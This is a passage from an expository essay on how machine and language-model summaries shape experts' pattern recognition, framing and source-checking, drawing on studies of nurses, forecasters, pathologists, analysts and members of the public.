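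Every sign in this scheme can be described in a sentence, and a language model could gather them from a dozen scattered notes faster than any nurse. But it would have to keep details as small as a centimetre of swelling and a little undigested milk, which summaries of large records tend to drop. Including Militello's list in the prompt would help with this disease if someone already suspected it. The experienced nurses also judged each sign against what was normal for that baby, and when a value looked odd, they searched the chart for an explanation.

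Militello relied on the nurses' memories of cases and did not measure how often their suspicions were right. *Clinician observation of physiological trend monitoring to identify late-onset sepsis* gives a rough idea of what clinicians can recognise from recorded measurements alone. In the study, clinicians looked at graphs of premature babies' vital signs and judged whether each baby had developed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The median clinician classified 67 percent of the recordings correctly, and 82 percent when highly confident. The clinicians correctly identified 53 percent of the recordings from babies with sepsis and 80 percent of those from babies without it. Advanced neonatal nurse practitioners did consistently better than the other professions.

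The numbers contained a real pattern, and experience helped people see it, but they still missed nearly half of the infections. The researchers did not also ask clinicians to judge at the bedside, which would have shown how much they lost by not seeing the baby. The graphs preserved the timing of every change, which a paragraph of text about the same readings would have had to describe.

### Rates of change and things that fail to happen

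In a simulated flight that Klein observed, three airline crews had to handle a fuel leak. All the flight engineers found the leak by comparing the gauges for different tanks. None could accurately estimate how fast the fuel was leaking, and none noticed when the leak stopped, so the pilots went on taking precautions they no longer needed. The gauges showed how much fuel was left, but to judge the leak, the engineers needed to know how quickly that amount was falling and whether the rate had changed.

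A text summary can include a rate if its writer thinks to add one. The engineers would have learned more from "Left tank losing fuel since 14:10, loss stopped at 14:22" than they did from the dials. But a sentence describes the situation when it was written, and a new leak at 14:25 would make this one dangerously out of date. An engineer watching a graph would see the line turn down again.

The order of events matters as well as speed. Klein notes that control-room operators often mistake the effects of their own actions for further symptoms of the accident. If an operator opens a valve and the pressure then drops, the cause is clear, but a summary that lists "pressure low" and "valve open" among the current conditions makes the drop look like a second fault. Klein therefore recommended displays that show when each control action took place.

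A missing event can be the most important cue, and it is often the hardest to put in a summary. Klein once advised a company designing an information system for teams responding to environmental emergencies. The system automatically telephoned everyone on the team, and one screen listed those who had called back. The person on watch needed to know who had not called back, because if the man responsible for extra telephone lines couldn't be reached, someone else had to find the lines. To work out who was missing, she had to remember the names from one screen while she looked at another, in the noise and confusion of an emergency.

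A machine with a list of expected callers could print the missing names at once. Checking for absences is easy when someone has specified in advance what should happen, as with a drug due at noon or a server that should report every minute. The fire officer had no such list, but he knew how loud a fire of that apparent size should be because he had stood in many burning houses. Nothing in the radio log would have led a machine to report that the fire was too quiet.

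### Reading the reports one at a time

The first of the Army studies that Sieck and colleagues describe is the closest experiment to reading a situation from text. They built three scenarios from real peacekeeping incidents in Bosnia and gave them to twelve information operations specialists, of whom six were experts and six were novices. Each scenario had 11 to 17 situation reports. The participants read these one at a time, with a map, and said after each one what they thought was going on. People wrote all the reports, and no machine was involved.

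Each scenario combined several stories with unrelated messages. In the first, refugees were moving into camps for the winter while sewage built up in one camp. The same reports also covered supply routes, a military exercise and a tour by officials. Nobody fixed the sewage, cholera broke out, and refugees leaving the camp carried the disease to another.

Experts and novices looked for connections in the same ways, even between messages the researchers had planted as noise, but the experts found more because they knew more. Novices were less sure what was relevant and more often dismissed an important message as noise. They also tended to take reports at face value, while experts were more likely to question the quality of the data. Experts were also significantly more likely to take from a message something to keep in mind, a possible action, or a problem to prepare for.

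Suppose a machine had merged all the reports into one paragraph at the end. It might have written that untreated sewage caused a cholera outbreak in one camp and that departing refugees spread it to a second. This summary would be accurate, and it would help a novice who had dismissed the sewage as a maintenance problem. But the reader would no longer have to connect the sewage to the disease or decide that the officials' tour was irrelevant, and those steps were most of what distinguished the experts. She would also find it harder to doubt a particular report, because she could no longer see which claims came from it.

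A merged paragraph produced halfway through is more worrying. Nobody was ill yet, and the sewage was one complaint among many, so a summariser could reasonably have given it half a sentence or left it out. An officer who read the separate reports at least had the chance to think of disease. The scenarios also covered several months, and a complaint that residents have repeated for weeks deserves a different response from one they made yesterday, but a summary like "Residents report sanitation problems" could describe either.

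The separate reports took a long time to read, however. Everyone had two hours, and the six experts got through only seven scenarios between them and the novices ten, largely because the experts had more to say. An officer with ten minutes could not have worked this way. Nobody in the experiment saw a merged version, so it cannot show how many of the same connections the experts would have made from one. They might well have read "sanitation problems" in an overcrowded camp and thought of cholera anyway.

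A later reanalysis also makes the experts look less sceptical than the first results suggest. Sieck and colleagues coded what eleven of the participants, five of them experts, said when asked to describe their understanding of the situation. The experts questioned their own interpretation in 32 percent of their sensemaking remarks and the novices in 37 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, though with so few people only a large one could have been. The experts seem to have been sceptical of the reports themselves, and a merged summary makes that kind of scepticism difficult.

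### Forecasters and their computers

Weather forecasters have combined their own judgement with machine output for decades. A weather model produces a prediction, which is closer to a recommendation than to a situation summary, but forecasters face a similar choice about whether to look first at the weather or at the model's output.

Some forecasters begin with the weather itself, at least for severe storms. Estupiñán, a science officer at the National Weather Service in Texas, wrote a training lesson that quotes a 2003 study of forecasters by Hahn, Rall and Klinger. They found that the process often starts when forecasters get up and look out of the window. Later, at work, an expert can look at a line of storms and predict which part will speed up, where it will turn and where it will do damage. The researchers credited a "fine set of cues" that novices often fail to notice. A CMOS Bulletin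 review of *Minding the Weather*, a book about expert forecasters, likewise describes the mental effort of forecasting as primarily visual. Experts study the shape of a storm line, which a sentence giving only its speed and direction leaves out.

Forecasters receive a summary of sorts when they start a shift. In *Masters of Uncertainty*, Daipha (2015) describes the handovers she watched at a National Weather Service office she calls Neborough. The outgoing forecaster sits at the screens and reasons through the displays while his replacement stands beside him and asks questions. This takes anywhere from a few seconds to more than ten minutes. In one handover, a forecaster coming on duty inferred that the unstable air must be high up, since "it feels pretty comfortable out there". Her colleague agreed, showed her the temperatures on the screen, and told her that the cold air arriving late was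 the most likely thing to ruin his forecast.

Although this briefing is as selective as any machine summary, the newcomer sees the evidence along with her colleague's account of it, compares it with what she has just felt outside, and hears where he is unsure. As Daipha puts it, she does not want to miss a beat but is not necessarily committed to his forecast. When he gives up the chair, she switches the screens to her own settings before starting work.

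Those settings make it harder to contrast experts who look at raw data with machines that condense it. Daipha found that forecasters short of time depended almost entirely on displays they had set up in advance. When severe weather threatened one afternoon, a forecaster called Phil loaded six sources on one screen and picked five of about twenty-five for another. He borrowed a colleague's radar layout because it was cleaner than his own. Within fifteen minutes he was ready to issue the first storm watch of the day. Phil ignored most of the available data, but he or a colleague had chosen what to ignore on a quiet day, and the data that remained still showed the storm.

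Neither account settles whether forecasters usually form their own view before they consult the computer models. Daipha writes that diagnosing the weather and predicting it are never distinct steps, so there may be no usual order. Forecasters clearly need to know how the models go wrong. Estupiñán gives the example of strong westerly winds over the Appalachians, which warm the air on the eastern side by more than the models predict, so forecasters there can raise the predicted temperature.

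He also describes an afternoon in January 2010 when several models forecast light to moderate rain for the southern tip of Texas but differed on where it would fall. The observations showed a sharp change in humidity across the area, and a forecaster who recognised that pattern would have expected thunderstorms. Thunderstorms did form, and they brought much heavier rain than the models had forecast. Estupiñán chose the case to teach forecasters that they can improve on a computer, and computer forecasts have become much better since. Still, the case shows that recognising a pattern can add to a plausible but incomplete machine account, provided the forecaster also has the observations.

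### When the machine finds the pattern first

The case for summaries starts with how often experts miss patterns that are in plain view. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in the Persian Gulf. Several crew members had announced that the aircraft was descending, as an attacking fighter might. Recordings confirm that it never descended, and the crew of a nearby ship saw it climb steadily. Klein rejects the popular explanation that the crew saw what they expected to see. The altitude appeared only as a four-digit number on a side display crowded with other figures, and by some estimates a person had to stare at it for five to ten seconds to detect a trend. The crew had to do this while hearing different voices in each ear and more from loudspeakers.

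The words "climbing since take-off" would have shown the crew the trend in under a second. Klein doubts that they would have saved the aircraft, because it kept approaching and ignored radio warnings, and a hostile fighter might also have climbed before attacking. But a machine would have kept track of a trend that people in a room like that lose. Klein also cites Politser, who found in 1989 that the standard layout of medical test results made it hard for doctors to see certain relationships, and that a better layout was easy to design. Militello wanted electronic charts to graph each baby's changes over time and highlight values such as an unexpected increase in girth.

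These examples concern displays of numbers, and most are failures that a better display might have prevented. None is a recorded case of a summary showing an expert a cue that she would otherwise have found too late. The argument that language model summaries can do this rests mainly on the volume of text. A doctor with ten minutes will not read several hundred pages, so a summary that mentions the one note about a swollen left calf gives her a cue she would otherwise have missed.

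Summaries work best when the decisive fact is meaningful by itself and can be described without expert training. Weak cues are harder to summarise because the machine must either mention them all or choose among them. If every summary in a neonatal unit listed each small increase in girth and each trace of undigested milk, nurses would read about possible bowel disease in healthy babies and might soon skip that line. If the machine mentions only suspicious combinations, it does much of the recognising for the nurse.

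### Learning to recognise

All of this assumes an expert who already knows the patterns. Klein reports a visit to a chemical plant that had replaced its old pen-and-ink recorders with computer screens. The recorders jammed and ran dry, but they let operators see many measurements at once. The supervisor admitted that he could no longer do some things, such as restart the process quickly, and said the screens did not give the same "feel" for the process. He was more troubled that new operators would start on the screens and never acquire that feel. This is one man's impression of one plant, but the same worry applies to a junior doctor who has met every patient through a summary.

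In her interviews, Militello was surprised to find few differences between her 14 highly experienced nurses and five others who had been in intensive care for two years on average. She suggested that two years might be enough to learn to assess this disease, but with only five nurses in the second group, that is a guess. If she is right, nurses form the patterns they will use for the rest of their careers quite early, and a summary tool introduced in those years could influence them more than one introduced later.

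Experiments with language models have so far measured learning in non-experts. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Melumad and Yun, in which participants used either a language model or an ordinary search engine before writing advice about gardening. Those who used the language model spent less time on the task, felt they had learned less deeply and wrote sparser advice. The study measured learning by participants' own ratings, and the task did not require them to weigh conflicting sources.

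Zhi and colleagues set a harder task. They asked 393 American adults to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a company's plan for dealing with water it had polluted and drop all lawsuits in return. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes and seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, including a leaked cost estimate and a campaign group's pamphlet. Some could also question a chatbot that had all the documents, either for the whole time or only during the first or last third. Afterwards, participants had to summarise each document from memory.

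With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. Extra time greatly improved recall for those who began on their own, but not for those who began with the chatbot. With 10 minutes, though, starting with the chatbot improved participants' essays justifying their decisions. The essays averaged 3.80 points with early access and 3.49 with continuous access, against 2.75 with none, on a scale that mainly counted valid arguments and references to the documents. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so people who have absorbed less may not realise it.

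The best-known evidence on the loss of existing skills comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, researchers in Poland reported that after experienced doctors began routinely using AI to spot growths in the bowel, they found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the examinations they did without it. The researchers compared periods before and after the AI was introduced and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. The AI also takes over some of the looking by marking suspicious spots on live video, whereas a doctor who reads a chart summary still has to examine the patient.

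The Polish researchers didn't test experts who used situation summaries, and neither did Melumad and Yun or Zhi and colleagues, but their results suggest that some effects are more likely than others. A summary replaces searching the record and connecting its facts, so those abilities are the most likely to weaken, or to never develop in people who start out with summaries. Staff should get worse at seeing that a baby looks wrong only if they spend less time looking at babies. They could even get better at it if they use the time saved on reading to be at the bedside more, though nobody has shown that they do.

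Machines might also help people learn by telling them how their cases turned out. Klein points out that people may never become expert at a task if they get no feedback on their decisions. Forecasters get feedback the next day, and Estupiñán urges them to compare their predictions with the actual weather and work out why any errors occurred. An emergency doctor often doesn't find out what happened to a patient she sent to a ward. A short summary of the final diagnosis, a week later, would let her check whether she had recognised the problem correctly.

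## How a summary read first shapes the reader's frame

The emergency doctor who reads the summary before she sees the breathless seventy-year-old takes her anchor cues from it. "Heart failure" and the water tablets he stopped taking suggest fluid on his lungs, and that frame guides what she checks. She listens for crackling at the base of his lungs, asks whether he sleeps propped up on pillows, and presses his shins to check for swelling. These are good checks for heart failure, but they give her no reason to ask about a recent long flight, which would raise the possibility of a blood clot in his lungs.

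She also interprets what she finds through the frame. His heart is racing and his oxygen is low, as she expected. His left leg is more swollen than his right, but legs rarely swell evenly, so she puts that down to fluid too. A clot in the lung would also have made his heart race and his oxygen fall. Findings that are equally likely under two explanations shouldn't change the odds between them, so those two signs don't help her choose. But she has now seen several things she expected, and she may feel surer than she did at the door.

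### Anchoring on a number

An anchor cue affects what kind of problem a person thinks she has. The anchoring effect, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, has a similar name but concerns how far a judgement moves. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to end up too close to it, even if the number is irrelevant. Someone torn between 20 and 40 percent can settle on 30, but there is no diagnosis halfway between heart failure and a clot.

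Numbers are easier to study than frames, because a simple model describes the influence:

final judgement = *w* × machine value + (1 − *w*) × own estimate

The weight *w* is 0 if the person ignores the machine and 1 if she adopts its answer. Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20 percent of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, then sees a program's estimate of 40 percent and changes hers to 28. She has moved 8 of the 20 percentage points between the two estimates, so *w* is 0.4 (0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 20 = 28). One common method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25 percent tumour cells, so if her first estimate was right, the laboratory may now run a test that misses a real mutation.

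Giving the machine's estimate a large weight, *w*, can still be reasonable. If the person's errors and the machine's are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best *w* is the variance of the person's errors divided by the sum of the two variances. If they are equally accurate, *w* should be 0.5. If the machine's typical error is half the person's, its variance is a quarter of the person's, and *w* should be 0.8. If its typical error is twice the person's, *w* should be 0.2.

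People often give advice too little weight. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved their judgments only about 30 percent of the way towards advice on average. It also cites a study in which family doctors moved about 54 percent of the way towards an AI's estimate of a patient's cancer risk.

Their own experiment measured the weight in 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real detection program that was very accurate on about half of the images and wrong by varying amounts on the rest.

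The AI reduced the mean error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's value had a weight of 0.44 and the person's own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. A second measure of reliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a statistically significant increase.

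These weights are close to what the formula recommends for two equally good judges, so they are not by themselves evidence of bias. Participants also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, which is better evidence of bias. They moved less in those cases, so they could partly tell good advice from bad.

Average error improved with the AI, but some answers got worse. Rosbach and colleagues checked which side of the 25 percent threshold each estimate fell on. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the participant switched sides to agree with it. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The researchers call those 38 cases, about 7 percent of the 560 estimates, automation bias.

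Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more common, as there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without. The resulting estimates missed the truth by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, but the errors varied so widely that, with so few cases, the difference could be chance. The 7 percent figure is probably too high, because some estimates near 25 percent would have crossed that threshold on a second look even without the AI. Nobody did the task twice without the AI to provide a comparison.

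More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Participants who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, perhaps because ending up close to a second opinion is reassuring.

The pathologists made their own estimate before they saw the machine's, which gave them a protection the emergency doctor lacks. If she reads the summary first, it has already influenced what she considers her own view. Suppose that view lies 30 percent of the way from what she would have thought unaided to what the summary suggests, and she then gives the summary a weight of 0.4 and her own view 0.6. The summary's total weight is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58, which is more than half, yet she could honestly report that she had trusted her own judgement more than the machine's.

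### Which comes first, and how much time is left

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes three earlier experiments in which people saw the machine's answer either before or after forming their own. In one, Rastogi and colleagues asked participants to predict how students would perform and showed them an AI's prediction at the start. When that prediction was wrong, people with more time were more likely to move far enough away from it. In another, Cao and colleagues had people complete tasks such as estimating a count, and showed them the AI's recommendation only after they had decided. People with more time were more likely to give up their first answer and accept the AI's.

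Together, the two results suggest that people in a hurry stay close to the answer that came first, whether the machine's or their own. Swaroop and colleagues directly compared showing an AI's recommendation first with showing it later, in a task about choosing medication. Under time pressure, participants who saw it first answered faster, with similar accuracy.

None of the participants in these three experiments were experts in the task. Rosbach and colleagues note that in the study by Rastogi and colleagues, people with some knowledge of the subject were better at moving away from the AI's predictions. They also cite work in which time pressure reduced people's reliance on automation, so the effect of time pressure probably depends on the task. All three experiments tested predictions or recommendations, which a person can accept or reject in one step.

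The study by Zhi and colleagues came closer to how people use summaries. Many of its mock city councillors used the chatbot to summarise or clarify the documents they had to weigh.

| When participants had the chatbot | Essay score with 10 minutes | Essay score with 30 minutes | Increase in arguments the chatbot had not supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.28 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 0.07 |
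| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.80 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.10 |

The effect of the chatbot's timing clearly depended on how much time people had, but the evidence from comparing individual groups is weaker. With ten minutes, only the people who got the chatbot last differed significantly from those who started with it, scoring lower. With thirty minutes, those who started without it tended to score higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

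The first and third rows are the most informative about framing. With thirty minutes, both groups had the chatbot for ten and worked without it for twenty, and only the order differed. People who began with the chatbot gained little from their twenty minutes alone. Their essays scored only slightly better than those of people who had ten minutes in total, and contained hardly any more of the writers' own arguments. People who had the chatbot throughout also went back to an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for people who never had it.

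Zhi and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's first answers anchored people's later thinking. But the same figures would appear if people who started with the chatbot felt they had done enough. The scoring also mainly counted arguments, so a high score does not mean the decision was good.

Starting alone also has a drawback. Among people given thirty minutes, those who never had the chatbot wrote more one-sided essays than those who got it at the end. The average gap between the number of arguments for and against the company's offer was 4.4 without the chatbot and 3.4 with it. The chatbot loosened the frame that some people had formed on their own. Eight of the 48 people who got it at the end had argued only against the offer until then, and they went on to add about two arguments in favour.

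When people had ten minutes, though, those who got the chatbot last did worst, and 38 percent of them made little or no use of it. Any design that withholds a summary until the reader has formed a view has to allow for this.

### Pilots and an early suggestion

The councillors were members of the public deciding about a subject new to them. Evidence about professionals goes back to the 1990s. In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for en-route flight planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 airline pilots plan routes using a computer system built on several different design concepts. The design strongly influenced both how the pilots thought about the problem and how well they did.

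*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997), a later paper by the same team, examines what happens when such a system is wrong. A system is brittle if it fails in situations its designers did not foresee. The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person, who is supposed to catch the failure using her own expertise. But when the computer suggested a route early on, the suggestion changed how the professionals assessed the situation before they had made any choice.

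Reading a system's proposal first weakens expert review as a safeguard. Suppose a system proposes a route south of a storm because it does not account for the forecast's uncertainty. A dispatcher who has not seen the proposal might start by asking where the storm could go. One who has seen it might start by checking the fuel and winds along the southern route, and find them excellent. Both have the same expertise, but the second has applied it to a narrower question.

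On average, the planning tool helped people find routes that used less fuel, and it made some users' choices worse only occasionally, when it was brittle. It produced recommendations rather than summaries, but its suggestion arrived early, when a summary normally would, and influenced how people read the situation as well as what they chose. A summary that recommends nothing could do the same if it makes one possibility prominent from the start.

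### Summaries and ordinary readers

Experiments on summaries themselves have mostly used the general public. In the largest (*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, 2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results describing benefits, four describing harms and four that were neutral. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

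The summaries moved people's attitudes towards the side presented by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. Only the summaries about harms clearly changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes somewhat more than one in the middle, but position made no significant difference to intentions or policy support.

Everything in the summaries also appeared in the search results below them, so people without a summary had the same facts. The shift must have come from what the summaries selected and emphasized, or from the authority of an AI overview. A chart summary that lists five signs of heart failure but omits the calf finding creates the same kind of distortion.

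The study conditions were very different from those in an emergency department. The researchers deliberately made the summaries one-sided, participants could not click on the results, and the typical participant finished the whole study in under five minutes. Summaries about benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic, which suggests that they would influence experts less. Summaries about harms did not show this pattern.

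Another experiment, on shopping, found a larger effect. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, researchers in San Diego had 70 people read either product reviews or chatbots' summaries of them. When the reviews were positive, 83.7 percent of those who read summaries said they would buy the product, compared with 52.3 percent of those who read the original reviews.

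*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, by the same team (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the summaries were, if anything, less positive than the reviews. The team had four language models, all small or old by now, summarise product reviews and news interviews. Another model then labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The label changed in 21.9 percent of cases, and for product reviews the most common change was from positive to neutral. That change should have discouraged buyers, if it had any effect. Perhaps readers find a tidy paragraph easier to act on than a rambling review.

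A changed label does not always mean that the summary distorted the review. One reviewer began by calling a tablet fun and useful, then listed its faults and ended by saying they were returning it. The summary kept the praise, the main faults and the return. The labelling model classified the review as neutral and the summary as negative, but the summary arguably captured the reviewer's verdict better than the neutral label did.

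Neither study varied whether people read the summary before or after the source. *The Product Manager and the AI Buffer*, a master's thesis by Profeti and Pinzauti, varied this timing with 36 students and people early in their careers. Each read three articles of about 1,300 words. Twenty-four also got a summary of about 250 words for each article, which they saw before reading one article, while reading another and after reading the third.

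Readers correctly answered 83 percent of multiple-choice questions about material in the summary when they read the summary before the article, 57 percent when they could open it during reading, and 64 percent when they read it afterwards. This may be partly because they spent almost twice as long on the summary when it came before the article as when it came after. The advantage shrank but remained when the researchers controlled for the difference in time.

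The timing of the summary made no meaningful difference to how well people answered questions about material it left out, or to how well they described the article in their own words. If reading the summary first had narrowed their attention to its contents, they should have done worse on those questions. This is mildly reassuring, but the group was small, and the articles were explanatory texts on subjects such as gene editing. Readers didn't have to give up what the summary had led them to expect, whereas the swollen calf requires the doctor to do so.

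### The case for committing early

In data/frame theory, forming an early frame is normal rather than careless, and experts could hardly work without one. A doctor who suspected nothing until she had all the facts would have no reason to listen to the man's lungs before she examined his knees. Emergencies also leave little time to wait. Mastrianni and colleagues found that clinicians in simulated trauma cases often made their first decisions while information was still coming in.

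An early frame also lets people notice errors, as it did for the officer who expected his water to have more effect on the burning house. In a joint paper that Rosbach and colleagues cite, Kahneman and Klein agreed that long experience makes intuition valuable for recognising patterns, but warned that biases often shape experts' intuitions.

This defence partly applies to frames from a summary. Experts have always received frames from other people, as when a dispatcher sends a crew to a house fire or a paramedic tells a doctor to expect a patient with chest pain. They can test a borrowed frame against what they know. The lower reliance of the more experienced pathologists fits this account, although they were judging a number.

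An expert who has built her own frame usually knows what it is based on. The army captain who blamed a helicopter collision on the clouds knew he was relying on the weather report, so he could tell which new fact ruled the idea out. A doctor who reads "heart failure" in a summary may not know whether it is based on a heart scan or on a guess that one colleague copied from another, so she is less able to tell which new fact should make her give it up.

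Whether committing early does harm depends on the probability *p* that the expert's first frame is right and the probability *r* that she switches to the right frame when the first is wrong. If she never abandons a correct frame, she ends up with the right one with probability *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*.

None of the experiments above measured *p* or *r* for experts who read situation summaries, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a doctor who goes straight to the bedside starts with the right frame 75 percent of the time and corrects 60 percent of her wrong ones. She ends up right in 90 percent of cases. Now suppose a good summary raises the first figure to 85 percent, but its wrong frames are harder to correct, and she corrects only 30 percent of them. She ends up right in 89.5 percent of cases, slightly less often than before, though she saves ten minutes. If she corrected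 half of the wrong frames, she would be right in 92.5 percent of cases and still save the ten minutes. If she corrected fewer than a third, she would make more mistakes than if she had gone to the bedside first.

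## Checking a summary against its sources when time is short

A reader can catch a wrong frame by looking up the records behind the summary. Kahl and colleagues, who tested the chart summaries in San Diego, write that physicians are responsible for verifying them. But people usually want a summary because they have no time to read the sources. Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001) describe an extreme case in *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*. An intelligence analyst had 24 hours to report everything he knew about one country's military command structure. Nobody had been following that country. His keyword search returned 42,000 documents, and he thought he could scan about 15,000 in a day.

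### Eight analysts and a lost rocket

The three researchers who had described the context catch a few years earlier watched ten professional analysts do a smaller version of this job. The analysts had no machine summary, so the study shows what happens to checking when experts have to get through many reports by themselves.

The analysts had to prepare a spoken briefing on when and why the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, known as Ariane 501, failed, and what the immediate effects were. The rocket exploded about half a minute after take-off on 4 June 1996, destroying four scientific satellites called Cluster. Its guidance software came from the older, slower Ariane 4, and one of the software's variables could not hold a number as large as the new rocket's horizontal speed. The analysts had between 7 and 30 years of experience, but none had been following this rocket. They had three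 to four hours, about 2,000 press reports, and a program for searching and browsing them.

Patterson and colleagues left two analysts out of the results. One had researched a different satellite failure. The other would not finish without a printer, because he was used to laying printed reports side by side and marking where they disagreed.

The researchers had picked out nine reports as especially informative. Four analysts based their briefings at least partly on these reports. They worked for 78 minutes on average, read 22 reports and made no inaccurate statements. The other four worked for 32 minutes, read 7 reports and made an average of 1.5 inaccurate statements each. Both groups got a similar number of the 20 topics right, between 5 and 11 for the quicker analysts and between 5 and 12 for the slower ones. One of the quicker analysts got 11 topics right and 3 wrong, and someone listening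 to his briefing could not have told which were wrong.

The two groups had almost the same average experience. Patterson and colleagues examined nine other explanations for the difference, such as better search technique, and concluded that the successful analysts had been more persistent. That is plausible, but the study had only eight people and did not assign them to work fast or slowly, so it cannot show that another 45 minutes would have prevented the quick analysts' errors. The deadline didn't directly stop anyone. Each analyst decided when he had enough, and the slowest took 96 minutes.

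The inaccurate statements came about in three ways. Sometimes an analyst filled a gap with an assumption. One said that insurance would cover the lost satellites, though none of the reports he had opened mentioned insurance. Owners often insure satellites, but these were one-off designs on a new rocket's first flight, and the 500 million dollars they had cost was lost.

Other statements repeated a mistake in a report. Two analysts both read an article that wrongly explained why the rocket had swivelled in flight, and both also read a report that contradicted it. The first analyst opened the contradicting report last, while trying to find out why testing had missed the software fault, and gave no sign of noticing the conflict. He then stopped because he judged from the remaining titles that nobody would have a different opinion. The second analyst noticed the conflict and chose the correct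 explanation because its source was later, more authoritative and not a translation. But he also remarked that the wrong version "sounds good", and he overlooked a report he had already opened that supported his choice.

The third kind of mistake was reporting outdated information. The analyst who missed the conflict also reported that the Cluster programme was over, as one of its scientists had said the day after the explosion. A month later there was talk of rebuilding one satellite, and within seven months the plan was to rebuild all four. None of the seven reports he opened contained these updates. Finding two independent sources for every claim would probably have prevented the other mistakes but not this one, because two reports from the first week of June could both have said the programme was over.

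All the analysts knew they should corroborate what they read. They described printing reports and going through them repeatedly with highlighter pens, one theme at a time, to see which independent sources supported each point. In the simulation they did much less of this, or none, and they said they also tended to skip it at work when busy. The program made corroboration harder by showing only one report at a time, so analysts had to remember what the previous one had claimed. Some forgot where a fact had come from, or counted two descriptions as agreement when both came from the same source.

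### Reports that already contain an explanation

The analysts rarely reasoned like engineers, although Patterson and colleagues had expected them to. An engineer might observe that the main and backup guidance units shut down together and infer that the software was at fault, since both ran the same program. The analysts had no bare observations to start from, because the writer of each report had already decided what caused what and arranged the facts to fit. The researchers call reports that mix facts with someone else's interpretation second-order data.

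Conflicts in this kind of material are hard to see, unlike a conflict between gauge readings of 40 and 60. One of the articles on the rocket said that the guidance platform had reset in mid-flight and sent out false commands. The other said that the platform had shut down and sent only diagnostic data, which the rocket mistook for commands. Both articles mention software, guidance and a sudden swivel, so a reader has to understand each explanation fairly well to tell that they cannot both be true.

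The analysts were expert at judging how reliable a report was. They knew that reports from the first days after an accident tend to be wrong about causes, that translations introduce errors, and that some publications are better than others. These judgements don't require much knowledge of rockets, and they allowed one analyst to choose correctly between two explanations that both sounded competent.

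A machine summary can leave out the information needed for those judgements. Suppose a model had condensed the seven reports that the less careful analyst read. It might have written that an overflow reset the guidance platform and made the rocket swivel, and that the Cluster programme would end. Both statements would have a source in the reports and sound equally firm, but the reader would not know that the first came from a doubtful article and the second from a disappointed scientist on 5 June. Another report contradicted this explanation of the swivel. The model could have mentioned the disagreement, but it could as easily have left it out, as in this example, or merged the two versions into one plausible sentence.

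A model could also do much better than the analysts did, because it could read all 2,000 reports. Patterson and colleagues hoped in 2001 that advances in language processing would let a machine recognise when a later report overturns an earlier one. A current model given the whole collection could probably list the predictions about Cluster in date order, which would have corrected the outdated claim in a few seconds. Whether a summary leaves out the date of a claim or helps the reader avoid relying on an old one depends largely on which documents the model received and what it was instructed to keep.

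### When the same evidence appears twice

Even a reader who checks the sources can draw the wrong conclusion from what she finds. Suppose the emergency doctor initially thinks heart failure and a blood clot are equally likely. She reads in the summary that an X-ray showed fluid in the lungs, which we'll assume is four times as likely with heart failure as with a clot. Her estimated odds of heart failure rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80 percent.

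She then checks the record and reads in the X-ray report that there is fluid in the lungs. If she treats this as a second piece of evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again, which brings them to 16:1, a probability of 94 percent. Her estimate of the chance that she is wrong has dropped from one in five to about one in seventeen, even though she has learned nothing new about the patient.

The check should still raise the doctor's confidence slightly, because it removes a doubt about the summary. If X-rays show fluid in 80 percent of patients with heart failure and 20 percent of those with a clot, and the summary wrongly reports fluid in one in ten cases where there is none, it will mention fluid for 82 percent of the heart failure patients (80 plus a tenth of the other 20) and 28 percent of those with a clot (20 plus a tenth of the other 80). The ratio is then 2.9 instead of 4, so she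 should have been only 75 percent sure of heart failure after reading the summary. Finding the report in the record should raise that to 80 percent. This confirms that the machine copied the finding correctly, but not that the radiologist read the image correctly.

Medical records make it easy to mistake repetition for agreement, because the same sentence often appears in several notes. In a French survey of physicians outside radiology, *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report*, 55.7 percent said that they copied the radiologist's conclusion word for word. A doctor who finds the same radiology finding in the emergency note, the ward note and the discharge letter may therefore be reading one opinion three times. A summary that mentions the finding once is better in this respect, as long as it doesn't say that several notes confirm it.

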